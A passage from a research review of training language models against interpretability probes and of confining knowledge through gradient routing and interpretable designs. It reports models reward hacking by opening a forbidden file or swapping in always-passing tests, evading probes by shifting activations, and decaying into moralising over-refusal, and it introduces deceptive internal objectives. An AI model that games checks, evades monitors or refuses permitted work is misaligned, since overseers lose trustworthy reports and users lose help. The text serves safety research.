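The weights appear twice in this formula because they determine which answers the model generates and also the activations that the probe scores. The product rule therefore gives the gradient two terms:

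$$\nabla\omega=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[C_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big]}_{\text{sampling term}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\nabla C_\theta(\tau)\big]}_{\text{activation term}}$$

Training on the sampling term makes heavily penalised answers less likely, while training on the activation term changes the model's activations so that the same answer receives a lower penalty.

For example, suppose a model gives a flattering reply half the time, with a penalty of 2, and a plain reply half the time, with no penalty. The expected penalty is 1. The sampling term could reduce it to 0.2 by making the model flatter users 10% of the time. The activation term could also reduce it to 0.2 by shifting the activations until flattery has a penalty of 0.4, but the model would then flatter users as often as before.

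Developers can choose between three kinds of scoring:

- Attached scoring includes the activation term. Backpropagation runs through the probe into the model, so training can lower the score by changing the activations directly.
- Detached scoring leaves the activation term out. The training software treats the score as a fixed number, as it would treat a rating from a person. The activations still come from the model in training, so they can drift as its weights change.
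- Frozen-copy scoring passes the text to a saved copy of the starting model and applies the probe to that copy's activations. The same text always gets the same score, however much the trained model changes. The developer has to keep the copy in memory and run it on every answer.

A fixed probe differs from a frozen copy because only the weights of the small classifier stay the same, and the network underneath it may still be changing. With detached or frozen-copy scoring, the model can still evade the probe in one way, by learning to write text that the probe scores incorrectly.

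### A probe for cheating and a forbidden file

A developer who wants to penalise reward hacking first needs a direction that represents it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) computes one as a difference of means from simple synthetic code examples. The internet texts that activated it most included a passage about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and one about an image-conversion system that hid information it would need later. Neither is a programming task, so the direction seems to represent a broader idea of gaming a measure. Goodfire also tested three open-source models on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs. Its broad definition includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory against instructions.

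Fel and colleagues used synthetic data from the same project, in which the runs solved general software tasks either correctly or by cheating. They made a second direction, specific to their experiment, by training a linear probe on runs from the model before reinforcement learning. This probe compared activations at the tokens where the model began a forbidden action with those where it began a permitted one.

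The experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion weights, read the numbers from one file. The prompt gave a range that contained the target and told the model not to open a second file, which contained the exact target. The reward was zero for a failure and 1.0 for a correct answer on the first attempt. It dropped to 0.9 on the second attempt and gradually decreased after that, but never below 0.8.

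Ordinary GRPO raised the share of runs that opened the forbidden file from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Penalising a random direction gave the same result. When Fel and colleagues penalised a reward-hacking direction, the model almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and by the end of training it solved 96 to 98% of puzzles without opening it. These are averages over three runs with different random seeds. Attached and detached scoring both worked, but attached scoring made the original probe much less accurate. Scoring with a separate frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B, using a direction from that model's own activations, also worked.

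Discarding every run that opened the file and comparing rewards only among the remaining runs worked in only one of three seeds. This is probably because a discarded run has no effect on the weights. Discarding runs therefore avoids rewarding the forbidden action but does not make it less likely, whereas giving those runs a low adjusted reward does.

Two details of the design make the result less impressive. First, the target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model could earn full reward without the file by learning this pattern. This shortcut counts as "honest" solving, though no developer would have intended it, and it probably made it easier for the model to stop using the forbidden file. Second, Fel and colleagues do not report results for the simplest alternative, a fixed penalty whenever the log records the model opening the file. An internal score is more useful for cheating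 that no simple rule can detect. The direction from general software tasks is more relevant for that purpose because finding it did not require examples from Countdown.

The trained models behaved similarly in a chess task they had not practised. Fel and colleagues gave them 512 puzzles and a forbidden file containing the best move. Before any training, Qwen3.5-9B opened the file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on Countdown, it opened the file in 99% and solved 1% honestly. The models trained with an internal penalty opened it in at most 0.4%. They solved 48 to 60% honestly when the penalty came from their own activations, and 71% when it came from the separate frozen model. Avoiding the file cannot explain all of that 71%, because the original model would have reached only 56% even if it had instead solved honestly every puzzle in which it opened the file.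 Training on Countdown must also have made the model better at completing tasks of this kind.

### Rewards for claims that are expensive to check

A program can check a Countdown answer almost for free. Checking every factual claim in a long essay takes web searches and judgement, which is expensive when training produces thousands of essays. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained probes to do this checking more cheaply. The work comes from Goodfire, and its method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), has five steps:

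1. Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model with 12 billion weights, writes long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks out the factual claims and checks them with web search.
2. Two probes learn from Gemini's labels. One locates claims in the text, and the other predicts which claims are false.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma reconsiders it in a separate conversation and decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
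4. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, having learned from Gemini's verdicts on earlier ones. During training they use the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma.
5. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by two written ratings from the original Gemma, one for legibility and one for staying on topic.

Because the reward is a product, an unreadable correction gets almost no reward even if the probe scores it highly. Corrections are harder to learn than retractions, since the model has to supply the right fact as well as withdraw the wrong one. The researchers therefore added a constraint that kept the two near a ratio of 60 to 40.

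After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with. Another 13 came from successful retractions and corrections. The remaining 35 came from inserting those retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The 58% reduction also depended on generating 32 responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose the best one.

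The monitoring probes and inserted corrections also reduced the untrained model's hallucinations by roughly 31%, so the headline figure combines their effect with that of training. The system caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. It corrected 22% of those and retracted 36%, which together make up about a third of all the trained model's hallucinations.

The clearest advantage of the probes is their lower cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to score the first 300 training steps would have cost about \$344,000, compared with about \$3,800 for the probes. The probes also outperformed Gemma's own written ratings. When the researchers generated 256 responses to each flagged claim and used either the probes or Gemma's ratings to choose among them, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently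 contained information about its mistakes that its written ratings did not reflect.

The trained Gemma made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce its hallucinations by saying less. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons, so their general quality hardly changed. However, Gemini provided both the labels for the probes and the final measurements, which weakens the evaluation. Training may have taught the model to match Gemini's judgments about which claims are supported, including any mistaken ones, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

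### Ranking answers by toxicity

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, ran a much smaller experiment with both detached and attached scores. Neither version used reinforcement learning, but the scores changed the weights in the same two ways. They had Gemma-3-1B, which had received no alignment training, respond to toxic comments from online discussions.

For the detached version, the model wrote five responses to each comment. The probe ranked them by toxicity, and DPO used the least toxic as the chosen response and the most toxic as the rejected one. This training reduced the share of toxic responses from 23% to 14%. Averaging the scores of ten probes gave 15%, and ranking with an ordinary text classifier gave 11%. The text classifier had an advantage because Wehner and Fritz also used it to measure toxicity at the end. The test had only 100 prompts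 and one training run per method, so the gap between 11% and 14% is three responses.

For the attached version, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on the toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity estimate to the loss as a penalty. Toxicity rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. This is not a fair test of attached against detached scoring, because the fine-tuning data pushed the model towards toxicity while the DPO data pushed it away.

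### Training through a probe on harmful requests

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) tested attached scoring on requests for dangerous help. The researchers work at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, independently of Goodfire. They started with two models that comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without the direction that normally produces refusals.

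At each step the model answered a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, and the researchers trained it on the loss

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\;1+z_t\big)+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answers and $z_t$ is the probe's score for token $t$, with positive scores indicating harm. A token adds nothing to the loss once its score reaches −1, so training stops pushing on text that the probe rates as clearly safe. The second term limits how far the model drifts from the original on ordinary instructions. The probe learned from 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. Libon and colleagues also tried a set of 16 nonlinear probes, any one of which could flag a token.

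With fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models kept helping with harmful requests. Their harm score, a judge's rating from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), stayed above 0.40 in every case. Training had shifted the activations of both harmful and harmless answers to the side the probe classified as safe. Fel and colleagues saw the same failure when they repeated the experiment with a fixed probe.

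Continuing to train the probe after every model update changed the outcome. On 40 harmful requests held out of training, a single linear probe lowered the harm score from 0.73 to 0.06 in Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.22 in Llama. The set of 16 probes lowered it to 0.01 and 0.05, respectively, while DPO with 750 preference pairs lowered it only to 0.15 and 0.52. The difference was larger when the testers wrote the first words of a compliant answer and had the model continue it. DPO then scored 0.66 and 0.73, compared with 0.01 and 0.07 for the 16 probes.

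Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the models' responses to harmful requests, so they do not explain the low scores. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama interpreted "bomb" as a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained no usable instructions, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. The loss penalises harmful activations but gives no example of a good answer, so all of these responses satisfy it. The models refused at most 6% of safe requests that sounded dangerous.

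When Libon and colleagues trained a reasoning model against dishonesty probes, its answers stayed coherent and its score on an honesty benchmark rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. In other studies, rewards from deception probes have produced both honesty and evasion.

The protection against harmful requests was easy to lose. When Libon and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model trained with 16 probes on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, its harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The standard Llama model, which had conventional refusal training, stayed at about 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. Deleting the refusal direction, however, raised the standard model's harm score from 0.09 to 0.76 but moved the scores of models trained with updated probes by no more than 0.07, because those models rarely refused anyway. This method alone is not a reliable safeguard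 for a model that is expected to be fine-tuned later.

### Replacing the loss with a reward

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmlessness experiment with the same starting models and harmful prompts, but used a detached score as the entire reward. They computed a difference of means between harmful and harmless answers, read it from a frozen copy of the starting model, and kept the limit on drift. Because a model that says nothing is harmless, they chose the version with the lowest harm score among those that kept 95% of the original general ability and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts.

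On the prompts used to choose the versions, training on the frozen copy's score reduced the harm score from 0.70 to 0.01 in Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.01 in Llama. Attached training with a linear probe reduced it to 0.16 and 0.19. However, the models trained on the frozen copy's score refused 14 to 20% of the safe prompts, compared with 2 to 10% for the attached loss. The table gives the results on prompts not used to choose the versions.

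| Training method | Mistral: harm score | Mistral: safe prompts answered | Llama: harm score | Llama: safe prompts answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.73 | 91% | 0.72 | 89% |
| DPO, with pairs ranked by a text judge | 0.38 | 91% | 0.52 | 90% |
| Attached probe loss | 0.21 | 91% | 0.30 | 86% |
| Detached reward, current model | 0.01 | 72% | 0.02 | 73% |
| Detached reward, frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.03 | 81% |

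The reward made the models much safer but noticeably less useful. Mistral did not answer a third of the new safe prompts, which would be unacceptable in a general assistant but might be tolerable in a product that handles sensitive subjects.

The table also shows that a detached reward from the current model reduced harm as much as one from the frozen copy, so freezing the copy did not cause the drop. The choice of direction mattered more. When Fel and colleagues kept the frozen copy but replaced the difference of means with a trained probe, the harm score after a compliant opening rose from 0.02–0.04 to 0.31–0.44. Reliance penalties on images had also worked better along a difference of means than along a probe's direction.

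The comparison does not show that a reward beats the best possible attached loss. Fel and colleagues used a single linear probe for the attached runs, while the best results in the Zurich and Tübingen study came from 16 nonlinear probes. Stronger attached training brought Mistral's harm score to between 0.003 and 0.05, but those versions failed the selection rule because they refused too many safe prompts or lost too much ability. Each setting also had only one training run.

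### Deciding which tokens to penalise

An answer can begin innocently and become harmful halfway through, so a single penalty for the whole answer gives training little information about where it went wrong. Fel and colleagues instead gave each token a penalty based on the harm at that token and after it:

$$G_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k z_{t+k}$$

The penalty extends roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ tokens ahead, where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. That is 10 tokens for $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma=0.99$.

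Short horizons worked best. The typical harm score after training was 0.02 to 0.07 with horizons of 1 to 10 tokens, and 0.09 to 0.19 with a horizon of 100. The difference was larger when testers supplied a compliant opening, with scores of 0.05 to 0.12 at the shortest horizons and 0.33 to 0.47 at 100 tokens. Fel and colleagues explain that a long horizon spreads the penalty over the whole opening of an answer. The model then presumably learns less about how to stop once it has started a harmful answer.

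Looking ahead was still useful, since training stalled on Llama when each token was penalised only for its own increase in harm. A developer could therefore start with a horizon of a few tokens and test the result with compliant openings, because the ordinary harm score shows much less of the difference.

### What happens in long runs

The frozen copy's reward brought the harm score below 0.05 within 10 updates on Mistral and 20 on Llama. Fel and colleagues then continued training. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, the harm score was still low, at 0.01, but the answers had become useless. They filled the 256-token limit with moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases. Asked for a defamatory article about a US president, Mistral replied that it was not a lawyer and that it strongly condemned illegal activities. The share of safe prompts that the models answered fell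 to 40% for Mistral and 58% for Llama.

Training could not change the frozen copy, so it changed the text instead. Moralising phrases receive low harm scores, and the reward did not distinguish them from a helpful answer. The existing limit on drift did not prevent the decay. Attached training also ended badly, with the text breaking down into repeated letters and fragments.

In the hallucination experiment, the reward included legibility and relevance, so a low-quality answer could not earn much just by scoring well on the probe. The harmlessness reward had no such safeguard, but it is untested whether adding one would have prevented the decay. Fel and colleagues suggest a stronger limit on drift or length.

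Problems can also appear early in training and then pass. When Fel and colleagues used a linear probe as the reward on Llama, the model refused almost every safe prompt between updates 15 and 30, then partly recovered. The harm score cannot detect this kind of failure, because it stayed at 0.01 while the answers got worse. Developers should therefore save the model every few updates and compare how many safe prompts each version answers, how long its answers are and how often its text is broken.

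## Confining knowledge or fixing where concepts sit from the start

Developers can let a model learn unwanted knowledge or habits and control where the network stores them, instead of penalising them. If knowledge of viruses sits in a known group of weights, developers can delete that group before release. If a concept has a known position in the activations, they can read or remove it without searching for it.

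### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to confine knowledge by controlling which examples change which weights. To confine a topic, a developer takes four steps:

1. Add new neurons to some of the layers, or reserve existing ones.
2. Label some of the training text on the topic.
3. Train on all the text, but in those layers let the labelled text update only the reserved neurons.
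4. Delete the reserved neurons, then train briefly on ordinary text to repair any damage.

In code, the third step takes one line per layer. If $h$ is the layer's activation, training replaces it with

$$\tilde h = m\odot h+(1-m)\odot \mathrm{stop}(h)$$

where $m$ is a list of ones and zeros, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\mathrm{stop}$ keeps a value unchanged but blocks the gradient through it. The forward pass always produces $h$, whatever the mask. Only the entries with $m=1$ pass a gradient back. An ordinary example has ones everywhere, and a labelled example has them only at the reserved neurons.

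Routing has an advantage over simply filtering out the labelled text when the labels are incomplete, because the model may also learn unlabelled text on the same topic mainly in the reserved neurons. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Suppose the model has to produce the value 1 on text about viruses, and its output is $f+g$, where $f$ comes from the reserved neurons and $g$ from the rest of the network. Labelled text trains only $f$ and raises it to, say, 0.8. On an unlabelled text about viruses, the reserved neurons are active too, so the remaining error is only 0.2, which training divides equally to reach $f=0.9$ and $g=0.1$. Deleting the reserved neurons then leaves an output of only 0.1. If the developer had filtered out the labelled text instead, the unlabelled text would have raised $g$ to 1.

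This works only if the reserved neurons are active on the unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared routing with DEMix, an earlier design that uses a separate module for each kind of text and switches off the others. DEMix removed the topic only when every relevant text had a label.

They found signs of absorption in a language model with 303 million weights. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradient flow through only one number in the residual stream, in layers 6 to 18. That number also came to represent related words, including Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had routed gradients only for "California". Increasing this number made the model write about California.

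Researchers trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of the fifth that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. Filtering was harder to reverse than routing when the labels were complete, but when they were incomplete, routing removed more than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 of those stories. Routing also worsened the model's performance on other stories, and the effect grew with the amount of routed text.

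A test on a larger model, with 700 million weights, used only 20 routed tokens, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the reserved neurons at first damaged the model's predictions on all text. After a short repair and retraining on two virology examples, the loss was 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on general text. The virology increase was still 0.17 with the 20 tokens left out of the measurement, so the removal extended beyond the routed words. But the method was sensitive to the choice of tokens, neurons and masks.

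### Masking gradients for individual weights

The original method masks activations, which also changes the gradients for earlier layers and still lets labelled text alter some weights outside the reserved group. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, corrected both problems with selective gradient masking. They calculate all the gradients as usual, then set those for the unreserved weights to zero before the update. They also sort the training text into three groups:

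- Text labelled as belonging to the topic updates only the reserved weights.
- Text that is confidently unrelated runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- All other text trains the whole network, which is where absorption can happen.

The main test aimed to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons were reserved for biology. The comparison included a weak filter that dropped biology articles and a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table converts each model's final loss into the share of normal training compute that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. A lower number for biology means better removal, but higher is better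 in the next two columns.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | Other subjects | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% | 92 million |

Masking removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and preserved much more of the related sciences. It slowed learning of other subjects by 5 to 6%. The filtered models did better on those subjects because they spent the saved compute on more articles about them. Masking resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, and much better than RMU, the unlearning method that Deeb and Roger also tested. The RMU model regained its biology after only 13 million tokens. All of these results are based on how well the models predicted text, since models this small can't do well on tests of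 dangerous knowledge.

Shilov and colleagues measured tolerance of missing labels more directly by removing Spanish from a bilingual model with 64 million weights. In one run, the labels missed 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of what the labels had missed. This share stayed at or below 2% even when the labels missed 40% of the Spanish, and it shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. Perfect filtering removed at least as much Spanish as deletion did, and even imperfect filtering left the model better at English than deletion did.

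The researchers also looked for absorption in the gradients. When they turned the masks off, Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more, relative to their size, than English text did. English text changed the unreserved weights more than Spanish text did, but the difference was smaller. This supports the explanation, although the size of a gradient doesn't show what the model learns from the update.

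The same training run can provide a knowledgeable model for trusted users and, after deletion, a safer one for everyone else. But with strict masking, the model before deletion performed only as well on biology as an ordinary model trained with about 15% of the compute. Looser masking improved its performance and still allowed strong removal.

### One model with removable modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended routing to several topics at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives every layer a small added module for each sensitive topic. In their main experiment, the topics were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code.

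For text on a sensitive topic, the shared network and that topic's module both run. Training always updates the module but updates the shared network only half the time. For ordinary text, training always updates the shared network and switches on a random module 20% of the time, so that the network works with or without a module. The developer can later turn each module on or off, so four modules give 16 combinations. Filtering the training data would require a separate training run for each combination.

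On a model with 800 million weights, GRAM nearly matched five separately filtered models while using a fifth of their total training compute. It added at most 10% more active weights to the layers that held the modules. When every text had a label, a simpler method that trains the shared network on ordinary text and then trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each topic did as well as GRAM. GRAM was better at combining topics, because switching on several adapters at once generally made the model worse.

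GRAM also did better than filtering and the adapters when half the text had no labels. Roland and colleagues measured removal by the share of ordinary training that would give the same loss on the removed topics, so lower scores are better. GRAM scored 0.60, and the other two both scored 0.85. A score of 0.60 doesn't mean that the model kept 60% of its specialist knowledge, because a model can predict much of a virology paper from general English.

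In experiments on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, filtering removed knowledge more effectively in larger models, and GRAM followed the same trend, though the two largest sizes had only one run each. To test whether the removed knowledge would come back, the researchers retrained the models on about half a million tokens per topic, a small attack compared with the 300 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues used. The researchers didn't test whether the separation survives instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Alex Cloud is an author of every routing study described here, so independent groups still need to confirm the results.

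### Fixing a concept's position

Routing confines what the model learns from certain data but does not control how the model represents it. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) instead choose a concept's direction before training begins. They presented the method at ICLR in 2026.

The method scales every activation to length one, so that all activations lie on a sphere, and adds two terms to the task loss. If $\hat z$ is a scaled activation and $v$ the chosen direction, the anchor term for a labelled example is

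$$1-\langle \hat z, v\rangle$$

which is zero when the activation points exactly along $v$. The separation term applies to all examples and penalises pairs that point in almost the same direction:

$$\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\langle \hat z_i,\hat z_j\rangle^{100}$$

Here $B$ is the number of examples in a training batch. The power of 100 makes the penalty tiny unless two activations nearly coincide. For a pair with a similarity of 0.9, the penalty is less than 0.00003. Without this term, the activations could crowd into a small area, and removing one concept would damage others.

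Fraser and Wielopolski trained tiny networks to compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. They anchored red to the first number, using about 83 noisy labels among 96,064 training examples (0.09%). Subtracting the red direction from the activations left the other tested colours intact but raised the reconstruction error for red from 0 to 0.28, slightly above the 0.25 that an output of plain grey would have given.

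Permanent removal was harder. When Fraser and Wielopolski deleted the weights connected to the first number, the network lost cyan as well as red, because cyan had come to depend on the same number. In another version, they added terms that pushed all examples away from red's position, most strongly early in training. Deleting the weights then removed only red, and the extra terms needed no additional labels. In the models they selected, the $R^2$ between a colour's similarity to red and the damage rose from 0.37 to 0.98 with the extra terms. These figures are favourable because the researchers chose the most selective of the best models from 60 runs. Across all 60 runs of the improved version, the average $R^2$ for deletion was 0.86, with considerable variation.

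Red is a much easier concept than deception. People largely agree on which colours are red, and a network that only handles colours has little else to represent. In a transformer, a concept might also bypass the anchored layer through the residual stream. The small number of labels is promising, but it doesn't show how many labels a language model would need.

### Models built to be readable

A more ambitious approach gives a model thousands of named concepts and makes it use them in its predictions. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Steerling is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of only predicting the next one. Its basic loss is the average error on the hidden tokens:

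$$\mathcal L_{\text{MDM}}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}-\log p_\theta(x^i\mid \mathbf x_t)\right]$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $x^i$ the correct token at position $i$, and $\mathbf x_t$ the partly hidden text. Because the model trains on texts with missing tokens, a user can later hide part of a prompt to see how much it mattered without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

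Steerling extends concept bottleneck generative models, an earlier design that adds two losses to the usual training loss. The concept loss trains the network to predict which labelled concepts are present. The orthogonality loss keeps a separate, unlabelled channel at right angles to the labelled concepts, so that it carries other information. An unlabelled channel is necessary because no list of concepts covers everything in a text.

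In Steerling, the score $\ell_y$ for each possible output token $y$ is an exact sum:

$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

The contribution of concept $c$ to the score is $\phi_c(y)$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no named concept explains. A user can change a concept and calculate its direct effect on the score, whereas a probe shows only that a model represents the concept.

The labels can still be wrong, as in the earlier concept models that Margeloiu tested. For example, even when the arithmetic is correct, a concept named "sports" might also carry information about gender.

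To produce the labels, Guide Labs built a system that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used them to annotate over a trillion tokens. According to the company's August 2026 paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the concept layer made models slightly worse, by an amount that stayed about constant as training compute grew a thousandfold. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and passed more of each output prediction through them. The concept layer takes up 4% of the weights in the 8-billion-parameter model, and the company expects it to take up less than 1% in the largest commercial models.

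Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. This suggests that its design reduces performance only modestly, but the comparison doesn't isolate the design's effect because the models also differed in their data and training methods.

In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs tested control over a model's concepts by giving prompts about weapons, self-harm and similar subjects to a version of Steerling without safety training. At run time, the company suppressed the concepts behind a harmful answer or replaced the active concepts with the pattern for "I cannot help with that". Together, these changes reduced the share of prompts that produced harmful answers from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs reports that this was better than fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 corrective examples, but the two methods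 used different base models. The company ran the test itself and gave no figure for how often the same changes blocked harmless requests.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a model's individual connections readable without naming any concepts. They trained small language models on computer code. After each training step, they set nearly all the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each part of the network, so each neuron had few connections. They then removed everything a particular task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

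For example, one of these models had to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close quoted text in Python. One neuron detected the opening quotation mark, and another detected whether it was single or double. An attention head then copied the type to the end of the text. Researchers could follow the whole calculation, but only because the task was simple. Making the weights sparser made the circuits clearer but the model less capable. The researchers estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability.

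### What each approach requires

| Approach | What developers need before training | Main cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | A topic and labels for some of its text | 5 to 6% slower learning of other subjects | 254 million weights |
| GRAM | Several topics and labels for some of the text on each | Up to 10% more active weights in the layers with modules | 5 billion weights |
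| Sparse Concept Anchoring | A concept, its position and a few labelled examples | Unknown for language models | Colour network with five-number activations |
| Steerling | A large concept library and annotated training text | Annotation, and a small loss of ability | 8 billion weights |
| Weight-sparse transformers | No list of concepts | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |

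A developer worried about one identifiable topic should first estimate how much relevant text the labels will miss. If they miss very little, filtering is simpler and doesn't reduce performance on other subjects. Masking or GRAM becomes worthwhile when the labels miss a lot, or when some users should keep the knowledge. Steerling's approach better suits a developer who doesn't yet know which concepts will cause trouble, as long as the library contains them. Weight-sparse models require the least foresight, but they currently need so much compute that they are useful mainly for research.

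### Why a disposition is harder to confine than a topic

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as cheating on tests. Cloud and colleagues first tried to route one in a five-by-five grid, where an agent could walk to a diamond, the intended goal, or to a ghost, which it was supposed to avoid. Only some squares were observed, so the training process often lacked information about which one the agent had reached, but the agent could see which squares were observed. Ordinary rewards taught it to avoid ghosts only when they were on observed squares. With routing, episodes that ended at an observed diamond trained one module, and episodes that ended at an observed ghost trained another. With 5% of squares observed, using the diamond module alone worked about as well as other methods did with six times as much observation.

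In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues applied the idea to reward hacking in language models. They added two sets of neurons to each layer, one to keep and one to discard. When a monitor flagged a run as cheating, the run updated only the discard set. Other runs updated both. They also trained the keep set alone on separate programming problems that offered no opportunity to cheat. At the end, they deleted the discard set.

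The model, Qwen3-8B, solved Countdown puzzles by writing a program and returning a test for it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by removing a rule from the test, or by changing the puzzle. The monitor detected only the replaced tests. When the researchers reduced the reward for cheating that the monitor detected, the model stopped replacing tests but learned to remove a rule in about 26% of runs. With routing, the model replaced tests in up to 38% of runs before the researchers deleted the neurons, and almost never cheated afterwards. In a version where cheating was impossible, it also solved 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had at the start. When the model was trained without routing, deleting the same neurons left cheating at about 22%.

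This success may not depend on absorption. The model could get full reward by replacing the test, so training put little pressure on it to find the forms of cheating that the monitor missed. If an undetected form had been easier to find, the result could have been much worse. In small exploratory tests, Ward and colleagues did not clearly see the separation in gradients that was found in the Spanish experiment.

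They then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of coding tasks. Half of the records involved cheating, and a fifth of those were labeled. When a prompt told the model to cheat, it never did, while a model trained only on honest records cheated in about 30% of tasks. Without such a prompt, most methods produced little cheating, so the test couldn't show which worked better. They trained one model per method and tested it on 99 tasks. The researchers point out that refusing to cheat when told to may also be a failure to follow instructions.

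Dispositions are harder to label than topics. Text on virology uses distinctive words, and 20 of them were enough to confine some knowledge of the subject. Cheating can't be identified by words alone, because the same command can be honest in one task and dishonest in another. A monitor that catches one form of cheating helps with the others only if the discarded neurons learn something that all the forms share.

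A disposition also uses many of the same abilities as good behaviour. A model needs to understand a test both to pass it honestly and to replace it. Because honest runs update both sets of neurons, some of that understanding can end up in the set the developer deletes. Ward and colleagues' models often did worse on the intended task than models trained with a reward penalty.

Missed labels do more harm in reinforcement learning than in training on a fixed collection of text, where the amount of unlabelled Spanish stays the same throughout. In reinforcement learning, a run that cheats undetected earns a high reward, so the model produces more runs like it, and each one can change the neurons that the developer intends to keep.

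Finally, a model that has lost a disposition, such as a habit of cheating, must do something else on the same task, whereas a model that has lost its knowledge of virology can just predict virology papers badly. For this reason, Ward and colleagues included a step that trained the keep set alone. Without that step, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of six small test environments, though omitting it made no significant difference in the Countdown experiment. Before routing a habit, a developer should therefore check that the monitor catches the form of cheating the model finds first, and that the model can learn the honest solution with the discard set switched off.

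## Training against deception and hidden objectives

Alignment researchers worry more about a model that pursues its own goal, and behaves well for as long as developers might correct it, than about one with a bad habit. During training, such a model would give the same answers as a model with the right goal. If interpretability could reveal a model's goal, developers might be able to train against a wrong one before it becomes established. The closest experiments test only whether training can make a model lie less.

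### What an internal objective is

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the base objective from the mesa-objective. The base objective is what training selects for, such as the reward in reinforcement learning. The trained model may itself search through possible plans and pick those that do well on some criterion represented inside it. That criterion is its mesa-objective or, more plainly, its internal objective.

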